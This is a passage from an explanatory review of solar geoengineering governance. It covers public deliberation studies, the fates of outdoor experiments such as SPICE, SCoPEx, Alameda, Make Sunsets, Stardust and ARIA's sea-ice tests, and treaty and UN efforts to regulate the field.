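On the first day, participants discussed climate change and possible responses, then learned about four geoengineering methods. The organisers avoided describing geoengineering as natural or as an emergency measure, and gave no cost estimates. For homework, participants explained what they had learned to a friend or relative. On the second day, they heard about the plan to pump fresh water up a 1 km pipe attached to a balloon, drew up their own questions and put them to a member of the project team.

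Almost all of them were willing to let the test go ahead, but very few were fully comfortable with aerosol injection. Their acceptance of the test came with conditions:

- The test had to be safe for local people and the environment.
- The team had to be completely open about it, and local people had to have access to the safety information.
- Funders had to give ethics and governance as much weight as science and engineering.
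- Funders had to explain how the project fitted into their wider plans for geoengineering and climate research.
- Work on international rules had to be under way already.

Some questions went well beyond safety. One participant thought it wasteful to develop a delivery system before knowing whether the technique worked. Others asked what a 1 km pipe could show about a 20 km one. Several compared possible accidents with the water-carrying balloon to Chernobyl or the 1937 Hindenburg airship disaster. Pidgeon and colleagues interpret these comparisons as a general wariness about technology that goes wrong in unexpected ways.

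The results suggest that members of the public can distinguish an experiment from deployment, at least when the organisers do so first. Participants discussed aerosol injection in general on one day and a strictly limited engineering test on the next. If they had heard about the test first, or from an opponent who called it a step towards deployment, they might have been less willing to accept it.

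### Five conditions that participants doubted

For *Living the Global Social Experiment* (2013), Macnaghten and Szerszynski ran seven three-hour focus groups in Durham, Newcastle and London in December 2011, with eight people in each. They left out technical experts because earlier research had suggested that other participants tend to adopt the experts' way of seeing the issue. Most groups consisted of people with something in common, such as gardeners, engineers, outdoor manual workers or mothers of young children. Participants had come to discuss "global issues" and did not hear about geoengineering until 70 minutes in.

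Some participants, especially among the engineers, initially liked the idea of buying time. As the discussion went on, their support proved conditional. Macnaghten and Szerszynski identified five conditions across the groups, and participants doubted that any of them would be met.

| Condition for acceptance | Why participants doubted it |
|---|---|
| Climate science is a reliable guide to policy | Most thought pollution was affecting the climate, but many distrusted precise official claims about how much |
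| Research can foresee the side effects | Nearly everyone expected harmful surprises |
| Research can show that the method works | Only full deployment seemed likely to settle the question |
| Governments can control how the technology is used | Countries might use it for their own advantage, or cut emissions less |
| Democracy can cope with it | Nobody could opt out, and governments had failed to agree even on emissions |

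By the end, most of the early supporters had become more sceptical. One mother said, "We're the lab rats", which is close to Stilgoe's argument that deployment would be an experiment on everyone.

The first three doubts partly match the scientific evidence on the limits of testing, while the last two stem more from the organisers' choices. Before participants discussed whether governments could be trusted, the moderators showed them material on past attempts to control the weather, including for military purposes. The moderators also asked what kind of politics the technology would require. Both researchers helped write the article arguing that solar geoengineering and democracy won't mix. Their questions were fair, but they made participants more likely to reach a similar conclusion.

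### Focus groups in 22 countries

The exercises described so far all took place in one wealthy country with a mild climate. To follow up on the 30-country survey by Baum and colleagues, researchers held focus groups in 22 countries, 11 of them in the Global South, and published the results in 2024. Each country had one urban and one rural group, for a total of 44 groups with 323 participants. Everyone received written information a week in advance. The sessions lasted two to two and a half hours, split evenly between solar geoengineering and carbon removal.

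Groups in the Global South were more hopeful about solar geoengineering, particularly that it could relieve extreme heat and improve food security. They also had a somewhat wider range of worries, including that richer countries might run the technology for their own benefit. The survey had found the same mixture of support and concern.

Groups almost everywhere wanted a global body to oversee solar geoengineering, usually within the United Nations system. They mentioned the World Health Organization most favourably because they thought it had handled the Covid-19 pandemic fairly well. Many doubted that governments would cooperate, but no group agreed that one country or a small coalition should act alone.

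Many groups, especially in the Global South, also supported small outdoor experiments, as long as they were well contained or remote. But they wanted the experiments to show how solar geoengineering would affect different regions, which a small test cannot do. The information they had received did not explain this limitation, so some of their support could disappear once they learned about it.

### How people want to be involved

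The moderators in the 22 countries also asked participants what part they and the wider public should play in decisions. The most common request was for more information and education, which participants usually saw as a first step towards other involvement. Practical action came second and formal consultation third. Practical action mainly meant planting trees and similar kinds of carbon removal, and few people could see anything practical they might do about particles in the stratosphere.

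Opinion was most divided over whether the public should decide directly. Participants suggested referendums and similar votes more often for aerosol injection than for any other method, because they thought it would affect everyone. But when discussing ways of reflecting sunlight, they were also most likely to argue that the public should have no say. Their reasons were that the subject was too technical and the public too easy to manipulate, and some Europeans gave the Brexit referendum as a warning.

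Trust in government also affected the answers. Chinese and Saudi participants were often content to leave decisions to the authorities. Some Australians and Americans expected officials to ignore what they said. Participants in about half the countries mentioned protest, most strongly against methods of reflecting sunlight.

These answers make it harder to define adequate public involvement. A referendum would satisfy people who want everyone affected to have a vote but alarm those who think voters would be misled. Consultation would be more acceptable to the second group but would do little for people who already believe officials do not listen.

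### How organisers shape the issue and the public

Bellamy and Lezaun (2015), in *Crafting a public for geoengineering*, argue that deliberative exercises do more than uncover existing opinions. Organisers decide what "geoengineering" includes and what to compare it with, and these choices help turn a loose collection of ideas into something governments might adopt. Bellamy had helped run the Norfolk exercise, so the criticism comes from inside the field.

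Their main example is *Experiment Earth?*, which took its two categories of geoengineering, carbon removal and sunlight reflection, from the Royal Society's 2009 report and presented nine methods with a short list of risks and benefits for each. Reviewers criticized the facilitators for often using scenarios of imminent catastrophe, which made research seem more acceptable. They also objected that facilitators had introduced biochar as a natural process and likened aerosol injection to volcanic eruptions before the exercise concluded that people preferred natural methods.

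Later organisers tried what Bellamy and Lezaun call "unframing". They began with broader discussions of climate change, added other possible responses and used experts more carefully. This corrected some obvious faults, but no setting is neutral, since solar geoengineering looks better when the alternative is a catastrophe than when it is a wind farm. Even in a broader discussion, organisers cannot consult people about a speculative technology without making it seem a more realistic option.

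In the Norfolk exercise, one man at first dismissed aerosol injection as "the realms of fantasy". After specialists mentioned research already under way, some citizens became cautiously more supportive. This is a small example of the normalization that critics of research fear, although the specialists had not argued for the technology.

The UK exercises moved opinion in different directions.

| Exercise | Who supplied the information | How views changed |
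|---|---|---|
| Norfolk mapping | Organisers and two specialists, who referred to current research | Some citizens became cautiously more supportive of geoengineering |
| SPICE workshops | Organisers and a member of the project team | Broadly negative views of aerosol injection gave way to mixed views of the test |
| Focus groups | Moderators, with no technical expert present | Early supporters became more sceptical |

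The exercises differed in too many ways to show that the source of information caused the changes. But their results make it hard to claim that learning more about solar geoengineering reliably leads people to favor it or to oppose it.

Organisers also decide who counts as "the public". They usually look for people with no settled opinion. This stops campaigners from dominating the discussion, but it also treats people who already care about an issue as less authentic members of the public. Pidgeon and colleagues accept this point and reply that a society contains many publics, so researchers need other ways to hear from people with strong views and people in countries where the effects could be severe.

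The 22-country study reports that no group discussed a ban or moratorium, but this is poor evidence that people did not want one. Moderators asked what should happen before anyone considered using each method, and the researchers think this question probably discouraged discussion of either. Even so, one participant in rural Australia said that governments should shut down aerosol injection.

The finding that people care about naturalness holds up well against this criticism. The Norfolk researchers deliberately avoided describing anything as natural or unnatural, but the citizens raised the subject themselves. Some thought biochar was unnatural because of how people make it, and one thought air capture was natural because it put carbon back in the ground. The facilitators of *Experiment Earth?* had not created this concern, though they may have influenced which methods people considered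 natural.

### Small groups and limited influence

Thirteen people cannot represent a county, let alone everyone a global technology would affect. If 10 of 13 randomly chosen people preferred wind power to aerosol injection, the share of the population who agreed could plausibly be anywhere from 46% to 95% (95% confidence interval). The Norfolk citizens were volunteers, which makes any such estimate even less reliable.

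Bellamy and colleagues reply that they aimed to explore the range of concerns, not estimate how common each one was. This is a good defence of the list of criteria, because even one person can raise a concern that experts have missed, but a weaker defence of the rankings, which combine the scores of a few people. Agreement with the other UK exercises adds only a little support, because a close-knit group of researchers ran them and often advised on one another's work. The evidence for concerns about side effects and international control is stronger, because they also came up in the 22-country study.

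A second objection is that deliberation rarely affects decisions. *Time for a Government Advisory Committee on Geoengineering Research*, in Issues in Science and Technology, describes meetings in seven countries, including India, Senegal and China. It concludes that these and similar efforts "have not been integrated into governmental policymaking". CSPO (2019), a consortium at Arizona State University, tried to make its project more useful by designing it for researchers, funders and policy specialists and including questions about consent, trust and safety.

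The SPICE workshops are the best counterexample, because the research councils had commissioned them to inform a real decision. The stage-gate review panel received the findings in June 2011 and asked the team to take them into account when planning how to communicate with local people, and to keep the project's risks and ethics under review. However, the workshops covered only half of one of the panel's five criteria, and participants had no power to stop the test. They also demanded international rules, which a panel advising UK research councils could not deliver.

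## What happened to the planned outdoor experiments

Almost everyone at the SPICE workshops was willing to let the balloon test go ahead, but it never took place. Opposition later helped end two American university experiments, while two companies and a UK public agency have continued their own work. None of the tests was nearly large enough to affect the climate. Talati, who helped oversee one of the cancelled experiments, describes the outdoor tests proposed in recent years as small, with no significant risk to people or the environment. Size and physical risk probably don't explain why some projects stopped and others continued.

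### SPICE, United Kingdom, 2010–2012

UK research councils funded SPICE (Stratospheric Particle Injection for Climate Engineering) in 2010. The project studied which particles might reflect sunlight, how to deliver them and what effects they would have. In the planned outdoor test, engineers would have sprayed a little water from a hose attached to a tethered balloon to see how the balloon and hose behaved.

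The councils withheld the money for this test until the team passed a "stage gate". A panel of academics and one representative of a non-governmental organisation (NGO) advised the councils, which made the final decision. Jinnah and Dove list the panel's five criteria. Two covered safety, risk management and compliance with regulations. Under the other three, the team had to communicate clearly with the public, think through future uses and their effects, and engage with the public and other interested groups.

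The public workshops took place before the panel's review, but much of the discussion with organised critics came later. After the plan attracted campaigners and journalists, the councils postponed the test while the team sought more views. Stilgoe, Watson and Kuo, who were all involved in SPICE, report in *Public Engagement with Biotechnologies Offers Lessons for the Governance of Geoengineering Research* (2013) on 29 interviews, including 12 with NGO representatives and 11 with scientists, and on a workshop with 15 participants. They looked for critical but constructive people, who then recommended others, and they do not claim that the results represent public opinion.

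The interviewees mostly agreed that the test posed no direct environmental risk but still needed more discussion. One said that "the trial wasn't risky" but "the purpose was the problem." Another called the test "the imaginary made real."

A patent application made the test's purpose look more suspicious. It was filed before the project began, covered balloon technology related to the test, and listed two SPICE researchers as inventors, although they did not own the rights. For one interviewee, this meant that "it isn't just a balloon in the air any more".

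The team cancelled the test in 2012, citing gaps in governance and uncertainty about intellectual property. Jinnah and Dove add that people still debate the reasons, and that Hands Off Mother Earth, a network of NGOs, had campaigned against the project. The stage gate made the team deal with questions that a safety review would have missed, but none of the five criteria directly covered ownership.

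### SCoPEx, Harvard University, 2019–2024

Unlike SPICE, the Stratospheric Controlled Outdoor Perturbation Experiment (SCoPEx) would have released reflective particles. A balloon would have scattered a kilogram or two of a material such as calcium carbonate in the stratosphere, and instruments would have measured how the plume behaved.

In 2019 Harvard set up an independent committee to advise it on whether the experiment should proceed and under what conditions. The scientists had already worked out much of the design. They planned a first flight from Kiruna, in northern Sweden, for June 2021, to test the balloon and its equipment without releasing any particles.

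In February 2021, Swedish environmental groups and the Saami Council, which represents Saami organisations in the Nordic countries and Russia, objected that the project had arranged a flight without talking to the Saami people, the Swedish government or Swedish civil society. They also opposed developing the technology without a worldwide consensus that it was acceptable. At the end of March, the Swedish Space Corporation, which was to launch the balloon, called off the flight. Harvard's committee recommended that the team first engage with people in Sweden.

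The team could have answered the first objection by starting earlier and talking to more people, but it had no way to answer the second.

Harvard cancelled SCoPEx in March 2024, citing technical issues and public engagement. The committee left a framework for reviewing individual experiments, covering engineering and safety, scientific merit, financial transparency, legal compliance and engagement with society. According to Jinnah and Dove, however, the committee called governing one experiment at a time "extremely challenging" and recommended it only where no standardised, central system exists. It also wanted governance in place "long before any research plans are finalized", which had not happened at Harvard.

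### Alameda, California, 2024

A month after Harvard gave up, a team mainly from the University of Washington began a marine cloud brightening experiment in Alameda, on San Francisco Bay. A machine on the deck of a decommissioned aircraft carrier sprayed tiny particles of sea salt into the air.

City staff had given permission, but the team did not publicise the experiment before it began. The New York Times reported that the organisers kept the details quiet because they feared critics would try to stop them. A day later SilverLining, an NGO that had paid for part of the work, announced that the site would be used for public engagement as well as research. The organisers therefore seem to have intended to involve the public, but only after the spraying had begun.

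Residents and NGOs raised concerns with the city council, which voted to end the experiment. Opponents of solar geoengineering gave much of the credit to groups such as Friends of the Earth and the Indigenous Environmental Network. Campaigners have reason to emphasise their own influence, but Jinnah and Dove also conclude that the attempt to avoid controversy appeared to backfire.

Announcing the test earlier might not have saved it, since the council could have refused permission at the start. But secrecy gave people a reason to object even if they had no firm opinion about solar geoengineering or saw no harm in sea salt. They could resent learning about the experiment from a newspaper.

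### Make Sunsets and Mexico

Make Sunsets, an American start-up that sells "cooling credits", releases sulfur dioxide from weather balloons. The company told the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) that its balloons had released about 0.1 tons in total, according to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences. That is roughly an eighty-millionth of the lowest estimate of the amount needed each year for 1 °C of cooling.

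The company did not need approval from an outside panel and did not consult anyone in Mexico before its release there. In January 2023 the Mexican government responded by announcing a ban on "any large-scale practice with solar geoengineering", citing the lack of consultation as one reason. The release was not large-scale, so the wording of the ban did not fit it well.

Mexico seems to have objected more to the lack of consent than to the technology. At a UN meeting in 2024, it condemned experiments carried out without the authorisation and consent of states, Indigenous peoples or local communities. Jinnah and Dove interpret this as conditional opposition and cite early research suggesting that the Mexican public is more open to solar geoengineering than the public in the United States or the United Kingdom.

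Make Sunsets stayed in business despite the dispute. The EPA demanded information from the company and said in July 2025 that it was aware of its activities, but Make Sunsets reported launching more balloons as recently as February 2026. Lack of money may be a bigger threat. Kloosterman reports in *What happened to Make Sunsets?* (2026) that the company had 13 months of cash left in December 2026. Many researchers would be glad to see it go because they think it makes more careful work look disreputable.

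### Stardust

Stardust Solutions is a much more serious commercial venture. Three Israeli physicists, including Yanai Yedvab, its chief executive, and Amyad Spector, founded it in 2023. It has raised $75 million from investors including Lowercarbon Capital and Exor, the Agnelli family's investment company. *Stardust has raised $75m to develop sunlight-reflecting particles* (Young, 2026) reports that the company has also hired a Washington lobbying firm. Stardust describes its work as research and development, not deployment.

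For its first three years, the company kept its particle secret and required scientists to sign nondisclosure agreements before studying it. In May 2026 it published six papers describing spheres about half a micrometre across, made of amorphous silica, a non-crystalline material also used in food. A second version has a calcium carbonate core and should block sunlight more effectively.

In SRM360's *Stardust Reveals Its Particles for Climate Cooling*, specialists gave the papers mixed reviews. David Keith, who helped lead SCoPEx, praised the work on coatings but thought the company was still a few orders of magnitude away from being able to disperse the particles. He also argued that an unfamiliar particle carries more unknown risks than sulfate does. Ali Akherati, who works for Reflective, a non-profit that promotes research on aerosol injection, pointed out that Stardust had measured the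 chemistry at room temperature. In the stratosphere, he said, sulfuric acid would condense on the particles and make their surfaces behave like those of sulfate droplets. If he is right, the new material would lose much of its claimed advantage.

#### A code the company wrote for itself

No independent body has the power to approve or stop Stardust's research, whereas the SPICE panel's advice could delay a test. The company follows a voluntary code of conduct. In April 2026 it published a 14-page safety paper in which it calls for harmless materials, systems that operators can scale up or down, and precise monitoring. Hiar (2026) reports in *Solar geoengineering startup sets its own rules* that Stardust's leaders would allow the technology to be used only if a national government judged it safe and necessary.

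That last commitment is weaker than it sounds, because one government could make the decision while the effects would reach every other country. Stardust would also profit from approval. *A closely guarded plan to cool Earth is revealed* (Hiar, 2026) reports that a 2023 presentation to investors envisaged full-scale global deployment as early as 2035 and revenue of about $1.5 billion a year. The company says the presentation no longer reflects its thinking.

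Many of the people who comment on Stardust have connections to the company or to other projects:

- **Janos Pasztor** wrote a report on governance for Stardust in 2024 and, as he explains in SRM360's *Governance recommendations for Stardust*, contributed considerably to its code of conduct. This makes his later criticism more striking. In SRM360's *Stardust Publishes New Details on Its Climate Cooling Plans*, he said that unless the company showed how it was putting its principles into practice, its endorsement of his report was "meaningless".
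- **Shuchi Talati** objected in the same article that nobody could independently verify Stardust's compliance. Talati co-chaired the SCoPEx committee, sits on the committee that oversees ARIA's experiments and runs a non-profit that is helping to write research standards for the field.
- **Amyad Spector**, the Stardust co-founder, is one of four authors of *Decision-Making on Sunlight Reflection Technology Needs Measurement* (2026), a commentary published on 3 December. It argues that engineered particles could help build the measurement tools that any decision would need. The same four people wrote one of the Stardust papers listed by Geoengineering News (2026), in *Stardust has disclosed details of the materials it wants to sprinkle*, so the commentary is not an independent assessment.

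Because of these connections, an article that presents several of these people as separate outside experts would make the field look larger and more independent than it is. The connections do not make anyone's claims wrong. Readers can easily check Talati's criticism, for example, against the code.

#### What Stardust has tested

It is hard to establish what Stardust has done outdoors. SRM360's *Stardust* cites a report that the 2023 presentation described low-altitude outdoor experiments with "test particles". The company says it was checking measuring equipment, using materials such as the white smoke from air shows, and does not regard this as solar geoengineering experimentation. The Alliance for Just Deliberation on Solar Geoengineering's *The Danger of Performed Governance in SRM* criticises Stardust for conducting outdoor activity without consulting the public.

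The company reportedly also planned to test its particles at about 18 km inside modified jets, which would draw in air from the stratosphere and keep the particles on board. Marianna Linz, head of research at Reflective, wrote in spring 2026 that contained outdoor experiments were "supposedly beginning this month". SRM360 cites later reporting that the company had no current plans for outdoor tests, and in June the American radio station WAMC described the company's laboratory work as continuing (*A solar geoengineering company*, 2026). There is no public confirmation that the jet tests took place.

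#### Private money and patents

Yedvab defended private development to DW, the German broadcaster, saying it would be a mistake to wait until governments needed the technology and then find the research unfinished. Keith replied that competition works well for products that are easy to test, but that he was much more sceptical about private money where "the whole issue is trust".

Reflective's *Workshop Report* points out that patents could reduce some secrecy, because applicants have to disclose how their inventions work, and suggests that more public research would help to balance commercial influence. But a patent application may stay confidential for 18 months, and once the patent is granted, its owner can charge for the invention or refuse to license it. Disclosure would help other scientists check Stardust's claims, but the company would still have a financial interest in what they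 find.

### ARIA's oversight of outdoor research

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has tried to address many of the earlier complaints in advance. Its £56.8 million programme funds 22 teams, and its governance work includes role-play exercises about who would decide on deployment. ARIA's *Programme oversight + governance* contains most of the rules for outdoor tests. The effects of a test must disappear within 24 hours or be fully reversible, and no test may release toxic materials. Teams must publish their experimental data and license any patents free of charge for research.

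A team that wants to work outdoors goes through several stages:

1. It shows that the test meets the technical limits, identifies the people who might be affected and finds out which permits it needs.
2. ARIA pays for public engagement, and local people can help design the experiment. If there is too little local support, ARIA puts the test on hold.
3. The team obtains an independent environmental and legal assessment and shares the findings with the community.
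4. An oversight committee examines the scientific value, the risks, the engagement and the wider social effects, then makes a recommendation.
5. ARIA's chief executive decides, publishes the committee's letter with a reply, and explains any disagreement.

ARIA's *Programme oversight and governance* (2025) allows the committee to refuse a plan the first time and send it back for changes, but the agency's leaders can overrule its final advice. The committee's main power is that its members may criticise a decision publicly. ARIA pays them £575 a day, whatever they recommend, and publishes their conflicts of interest. For example, the chair's university receives money from the programme, and someone from Talati's non-profit belongs to a funded team. Jack Stilgoe, who studied SPICE from the inside, is also a member.

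#### The first approved tests

The first outdoor tests to reach the committee aimed to thicken Arctic sea ice. Two organisations, Real Ice and Arctic Reflections, wanted to pump seawater onto the ice at sites in Nunavut, in northern Canada. Thicker ice might survive longer into summer and reflect more sunlight. Because the thickened ice lasts much longer than a day, the tests could meet ARIA's limits only by being reversible.

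In December 2025, the ARIA Oversight Committee (2025) recommended funding the tests, provided that ARIA confirmed they complied with the law and respected Indigenous rights. The teams had already spent a lot of time with nearby communities, and the documents included a letter of support from a local hunters' and trappers' organisation. The committee praised this engagement but did not think it was enough.

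The committee wanted ARIA to seek free, prior and informed consent, meaning that people agree in advance, without pressure and with a full understanding of the plan. This consent would come from the Inuit Circumpolar Council and Inuit Tapiriit Kanatami, which represent Inuit far beyond the test sites. Until then, ARIA and the researchers had contacted people associated with these bodies only by email and in informal conversations. The committee suggested that ARIA consider postponing the tests if consent did not come in time.

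The committee's reasoning was close to that of SPICE's critics. The tests were small, but Real Ice says its mission is to "prove and scale" ways of preserving sea ice, so the people consulted should include those whom a larger project would affect. A community near a test site can judge a pump's noise and safety, but it cannot consent on behalf of everyone who depends on Arctic ice.

ARIA (2025) approved the funding with conditions. The application documents describe a field test at Cambridge Bay in January 2026. The approval does not show that the tests went as planned or that the two Inuit bodies consented.

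Other planned work is more limited. According to the Wikipedia article *Exploring Climate Cooling Programme*, one project will expose milligrams of mineral dust to the stratosphere and bring it back to Earth without releasing any. In reply to a request for information, ARIA has also promised to publish an independent environmental assessment before any outdoor experiment begins. In November 2026, ARIA's *Who decides?* still described the programme as an effort to find out whether climate cooling could "ever be feasible, scalable, safe, and governable".

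### Why some projects stopped

| Project | Material | Who reviewed it | When consultation took place | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPICE | Water | Panel advising the research councils | Public workshops before the review; many NGO interviews after the plan became controversial | Team cancelled the test |
| SCoPEx | Mineral particles, but none on the first flight | Committee advising Harvard | No adequate engagement in Sweden before the planned flight | Harvard ended the project |
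| Alameda | Sea salt | City staff, then the city council | After spraying began | Council stopped it |
| Make Sunsets | Sulfur dioxide | No independent panel | None before the release in Mexico | Still launching in February 2026 |
| Stardust | Smoke and similar materials in early checks | No independent body with power to stop it | None before the early outdoor activity, according to critics | Research continues |
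| ARIA sea-ice tests | Seawater | Oversight committee and local permitting bodies | Local engagement before funding approval | Approved in December 2025 |

Late consultation is the most obvious weakness in the cancelled projects. This criticism fits Alameda best and SCoPEx fairly well. It fits SPICE less well, because members of the public discussed the test early and nearly all accepted it. The opposition to SPICE came from organised groups that the workshops had deliberately left out. Early consultation seems to help only if it includes the people most likely to object, and even then they may refuse. The two companies did far less consultation than SPICE, and both are still operating.

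Secrecy does not explain the pattern either. The Alameda team hid its plans, but SPICE and SCoPEx were well known long before they ended. Stilgoe and colleagues describe one project, E-PEACE, in which saying less about the purpose may have helped. It carried out an outdoor experiment on cloud formation at about the same time as SPICE. Its results were clearly relevant to geoengineering, but its researchers did not call it a geoengineering project, and it attracted less attention. Researchers have a reason to avoid the geoengineering label if scrutiny depends on it.

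Ownership mattered in SPICE, where a patent made critics doubt the researchers' motives. But the accounts of SCoPEx and Alameda do not mention a patent dispute, and Stardust has continued while seeking exclusive rights to its particle. ARIA's rules on data and licensing are a sensible way to remove one source of distrust, but they would not satisfy people who oppose the research regardless of who owns it.

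In nearly every case, people opposed solar geoengineering itself. That opposition explains why spraying water or salt could become controversial, and why more safety data would probably not have ended the argument. But the surviving projects faced it too, so it cannot by itself explain why other projects stopped.

Opponents could probably stop a project only when it depended on an institution that had to listen to them. The research councils answered to the British government, Harvard and the Swedish Space Corporation had reputations to protect, and voters had elected Alameda's council. The companies Make Sunsets and Stardust depend mainly on customers and investors who already support their work. Mexico could prohibit activities in its own territory, but it could not close Make Sunsets, an American company.

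If this is right, public pressure has mostly stopped the researchers who were easiest to hold to account. Quentin Scott of the Chesapeake Climate Action Network, an American environmental group, makes the related argument about Stardust that the US government's failure to fund research has let private companies shape the field. Supporters of a non-use agreement could reply that governments should restrict the companies as well. Expanding public research or ending private research would narrow the gap between the two.

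This explanation rests on six projects that differ in country, method, decade and funding. With so few cases, several explanations can fit equally well, and one more cancellation could change the conclusion. People who cancel a project also choose which reasons to announce. Harvard mentioned technical problems, so SCoPEx might have struggled even without opposition in Sweden.

The cases also influenced one another. The Alameda organisers knew that critics had fought earlier experiments, which helps to explain their silence, and ARIA recruited people who had worked on SPICE and SCoPEx. Better consultation may partly explain why ARIA approved the sea-ice tests, but so may the method, since thickening ice in one place may seem less threatening than putting particles into the stratosphere. ARIA has not yet shown that the same procedure could win consent for a stratospheric experiment.

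Controversial projects are also easier to find than quiet ones. Young mentions Australian researchers who have sprayed seawater over the Great Barrier Reef to brighten clouds and protect the coral, a project with an obvious local benefit. He also mentions the Arctic Ice Project, which wanted to spread tiny hollow glass beads over sea ice and ended its research amid environmental concerns. A fair comparison would need a complete list of outdoor tests, including those nobody protested. SRM360 keeps a tracker that could be a starting point, but it includes Stardust's equipment checks, which the company says were not solar geoengineering experiments.

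## Treaties, national laws and voluntary codes

After opponents objected, a research team ended SPICE, a university ended SCoPEx and a city council ended the Alameda spraying. No treaty stopped any of them. Many observers conclude that solar geoengineering has a "governance gap", meaning that no international rules cover it. Others find that many rules apply to it but few are binding.

### Is the field ungoverned?

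Official reports often describe a gap in governance. A 2025 UNEP issues note, citing the Royal Society, found no agreed multilateral norms or institutions for governing research or experiments. It also estimated that over 98% of research funding goes to institutions in high-income countries. Where formal rules are missing, those institutions have the most influence over how people in the field behave.

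Jinnah and Dove argue that solar geoengineering is already governed. They trace the history of its governance from 2006 to 2024 through about 30 milestones, including expert assessments, codes of conduct, UN negotiations and disputes over experiments. They count proposals by academics and NGOs as governance and don't try to measure their influence. Only three of the milestones involve a prohibition by a public authority: Mexico's response to Make Sunsets, the Alameda council's vote and a law in Tennessee.

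Jinnah and Dove call the existing governance "fragmented, weak, reactive", so they disagree less than it first appears with the view that there is a governance gap. UNEP looked for agreed international rules on solar geoengineering research, and Jinnah and Dove do not claim to have found any that bind governments.

A stronger objection to the gap view is that existing treaties already cover many of the technology's possible effects. *Regulating the Unthinkable* (Alemanno and Sugiyama, 2026) describes a study by Ruddigkeit, Bruggink and Gupta that matched each type of harm to the treaties and institutions responsible for it. The study separates gaps, where no rule or institution covers an important harm, from deficits, where rules exist but some countries have not joined or nobody enforces them. It finds deficits but a smaller gap than people often claim.

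| Treaty | What it covers | Why it might not restrain a government |
|---|---|---|
| Vienna Convention and Montreal Protocol | Damage to the ozone layer | The Protocol does not list sulfur dioxide among the substances it controls |
| Environmental Modification Convention (ENMOD) | Military or other hostile manipulation of the environment | It leaves peaceful uses alone |
| Convention on Biological Diversity | Harm to species and ecosystems | The United States never joined, and the decision on geoengineering is not binding |
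| London Protocol | Dumping material in the sea | It does not reach the stratosphere, and its geoengineering amendment is not in force |
| Human rights covenants | Harm to life, health and food supplies | People can rarely bring claims against a foreign government |

All three researchers also contributed to a statement in favour of a non-use agreement, and their conclusion that existing law mainly restricts solar geoengineering supports that position. But anyone can check which harms the treaties cover, because the texts are public.

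Rules about effects are harder to use than rules about an activity. Suppose the United States began injecting sulfur dioxide and another country then suffered a drought. That country could invoke every state's general duty to prevent significant harm across its borders, but it would have to show that the injections had caused the drought. This would be difficult because natural variability could hide a programme's effect on local weather for a decade. Under a rule against the injections themselves, the country would only have to show that they had taken place.

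### The 2010 biodiversity decision

The closest thing to such a rule is an October 2010 decision by the parties to the Convention on Biological Diversity (CBD). They invited governments to ensure that no climate-related geoengineering that may affect biodiversity takes place without an adequate scientific basis and proper consideration of the risks. They exempted small-scale research in a "controlled setting", provided that researchers need the data and assess the environmental impact beforehand.

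Campaigners and some lawyers call this decision a moratorium, but Jinnah and Dove say that is inaccurate. The parties "invited" one another to act, whereas a binding obligation would have used "shall". The decision also applies only to activities that may affect biodiversity, and the United States, where much of the research takes place, is not a party to the convention. Alemanno and Sugiyama call it a "hotly contested de facto moratorium".

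The decision is structured like a moratorium, since it sets conditions that must be met before work can begin, but it has only the legal force of a recommendation. Ignoring it would not in itself break the convention, though a government that did so would have to explain why it had abandoned a position that almost every country accepted.

The exception for research is also unclear, because a balloon in the stratosphere is arguably not a controlled setting in the way a laboratory is. But releasing a kilogram of particles would probably not affect biodiversity, in which case the decision would not apply. Jinnah and Dove read the decision this way and conclude that it allows most of the outdoor experiments researchers have proposed.

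### The London Protocol amendment

Governments have written one set of binding rules specifically for geoengineering, but it is not in force. It is a 2013 amendment on marine geoengineering to the London Protocol, a 1996 treaty on dumping at sea. Five years before adopting the amendment, the treaty's parties had discouraged companies from fertilising the ocean with iron.

The amendment lists the methods it regulates. Governments must not allow anyone to put material into the sea for a listed method unless the list permits it and the project obtains a licence. So far the list contains only ocean fertilisation, which governments may license only as legitimate scientific research, but the parties can add other methods later. An assessment framework explains how to tell legitimate research from a commercial project, for instance by checking whether anyone stands to gain financially.

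The amendment avoids two problems with the CBD decision by using mandatory language and specifying who must approve an experiment and on what grounds. However, it takes effect only when two-thirds of the Protocol's more than 50 parties have accepted it, and a decade after its adoption only a handful had. The United States has signed the Protocol but not ratified it.

In 2022 the parties began examining other methods, including marine cloud brightening. It is debatable whether spraying salt into the air counts as placing material in the sea, although most of the salt would end up there. The amendment does not cover stratospheric aerosol injection, but it shows that negotiators can distinguish research from deployment in a legal text, one of the main things a treaty on solar geoengineering would have to do.

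### Two withdrawn resolutions

The UN Environment Assembly has twice considered solar geoengineering. It is open to all UN member states and normally meets every two years. Its resolutions can instruct the UN Environment Programme (UNEP) to carry out work, but they do not bind governments.

In 2019 Switzerland proposed that the Assembly request an assessment of geoengineering technologies, their risks and benefits, and the options for governing them. Ten other countries supported the proposal, including Burkina Faso, Mali, Niger and Senegal. According to Jinnah and Dove, delegates disagreed about what governance already existed and how to treat the precautionary principle, and many lacked technical knowledge. The United States and Saudi Arabia were the most prominent opponents and preferred to leave the assessment to the IPCC. The European Union wanted stronger language on precaution, which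 the United States resisted. Switzerland withdrew the proposal before a vote.

Switzerland tried again in 2024 with a nearly identical proposal, this time joined by Guinea, Senegal, Monaco, Georgia and Israel. There is no public summary of the negotiations, and observers' accounts differ in places, but the main positions are clear.

| Countries | Position in 2024 |
|---|---|
| Switzerland and its co-sponsors | Wanted UNEP to gather evidence on the technology |
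| African Group | Opposed the proposal as drafted, supported non-use and wanted UNEP to compile governments' views |
| Colombia, Fiji, Mexico, Pakistan and Vanuatu | Supported the African Group |
| United States, Saudi Arabia and Japan | Opposed acknowledging the African call for non-use |

Djibouti, speaking for the African Group, warned of "severe and maybe even existential risks to Africa and to the world". It also warned of moral hazard, saying governments would treat the technology as a silver bullet. Yet the African Group was willing to have UNEP lead international governance work, and suggested a scientific consultative group with balanced regional membership. In an opinion article for Project Syndicate, Mulugetta and co-authors wrote that African countries had resisted the Swiss text because they believed research had already shown the risks to be catastrophic.

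Negotiators then reduced the proposal to a request for a report on how UNEP might create a public collection of existing information. Delegates still disagreed about which institutions should take part, whether to study benefits as well as risks, and whether to include social science, and the sponsors withdrew the text, again without a vote.

Governments could not agree even to compile a set of documents, because each side had reasons to prefer no text to one it disliked. If the Assembly had asked UNEP to study the benefits, supporters could have cited the request as a sign that solar geoengineering was a normal policy option. If it had acknowledged the call for non-use, opponents could have cited that as a step towards a ban. Decisions at the Assembly usually require consensus, so a few determined countries on either side were enough to block the text.

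### What governments have done since

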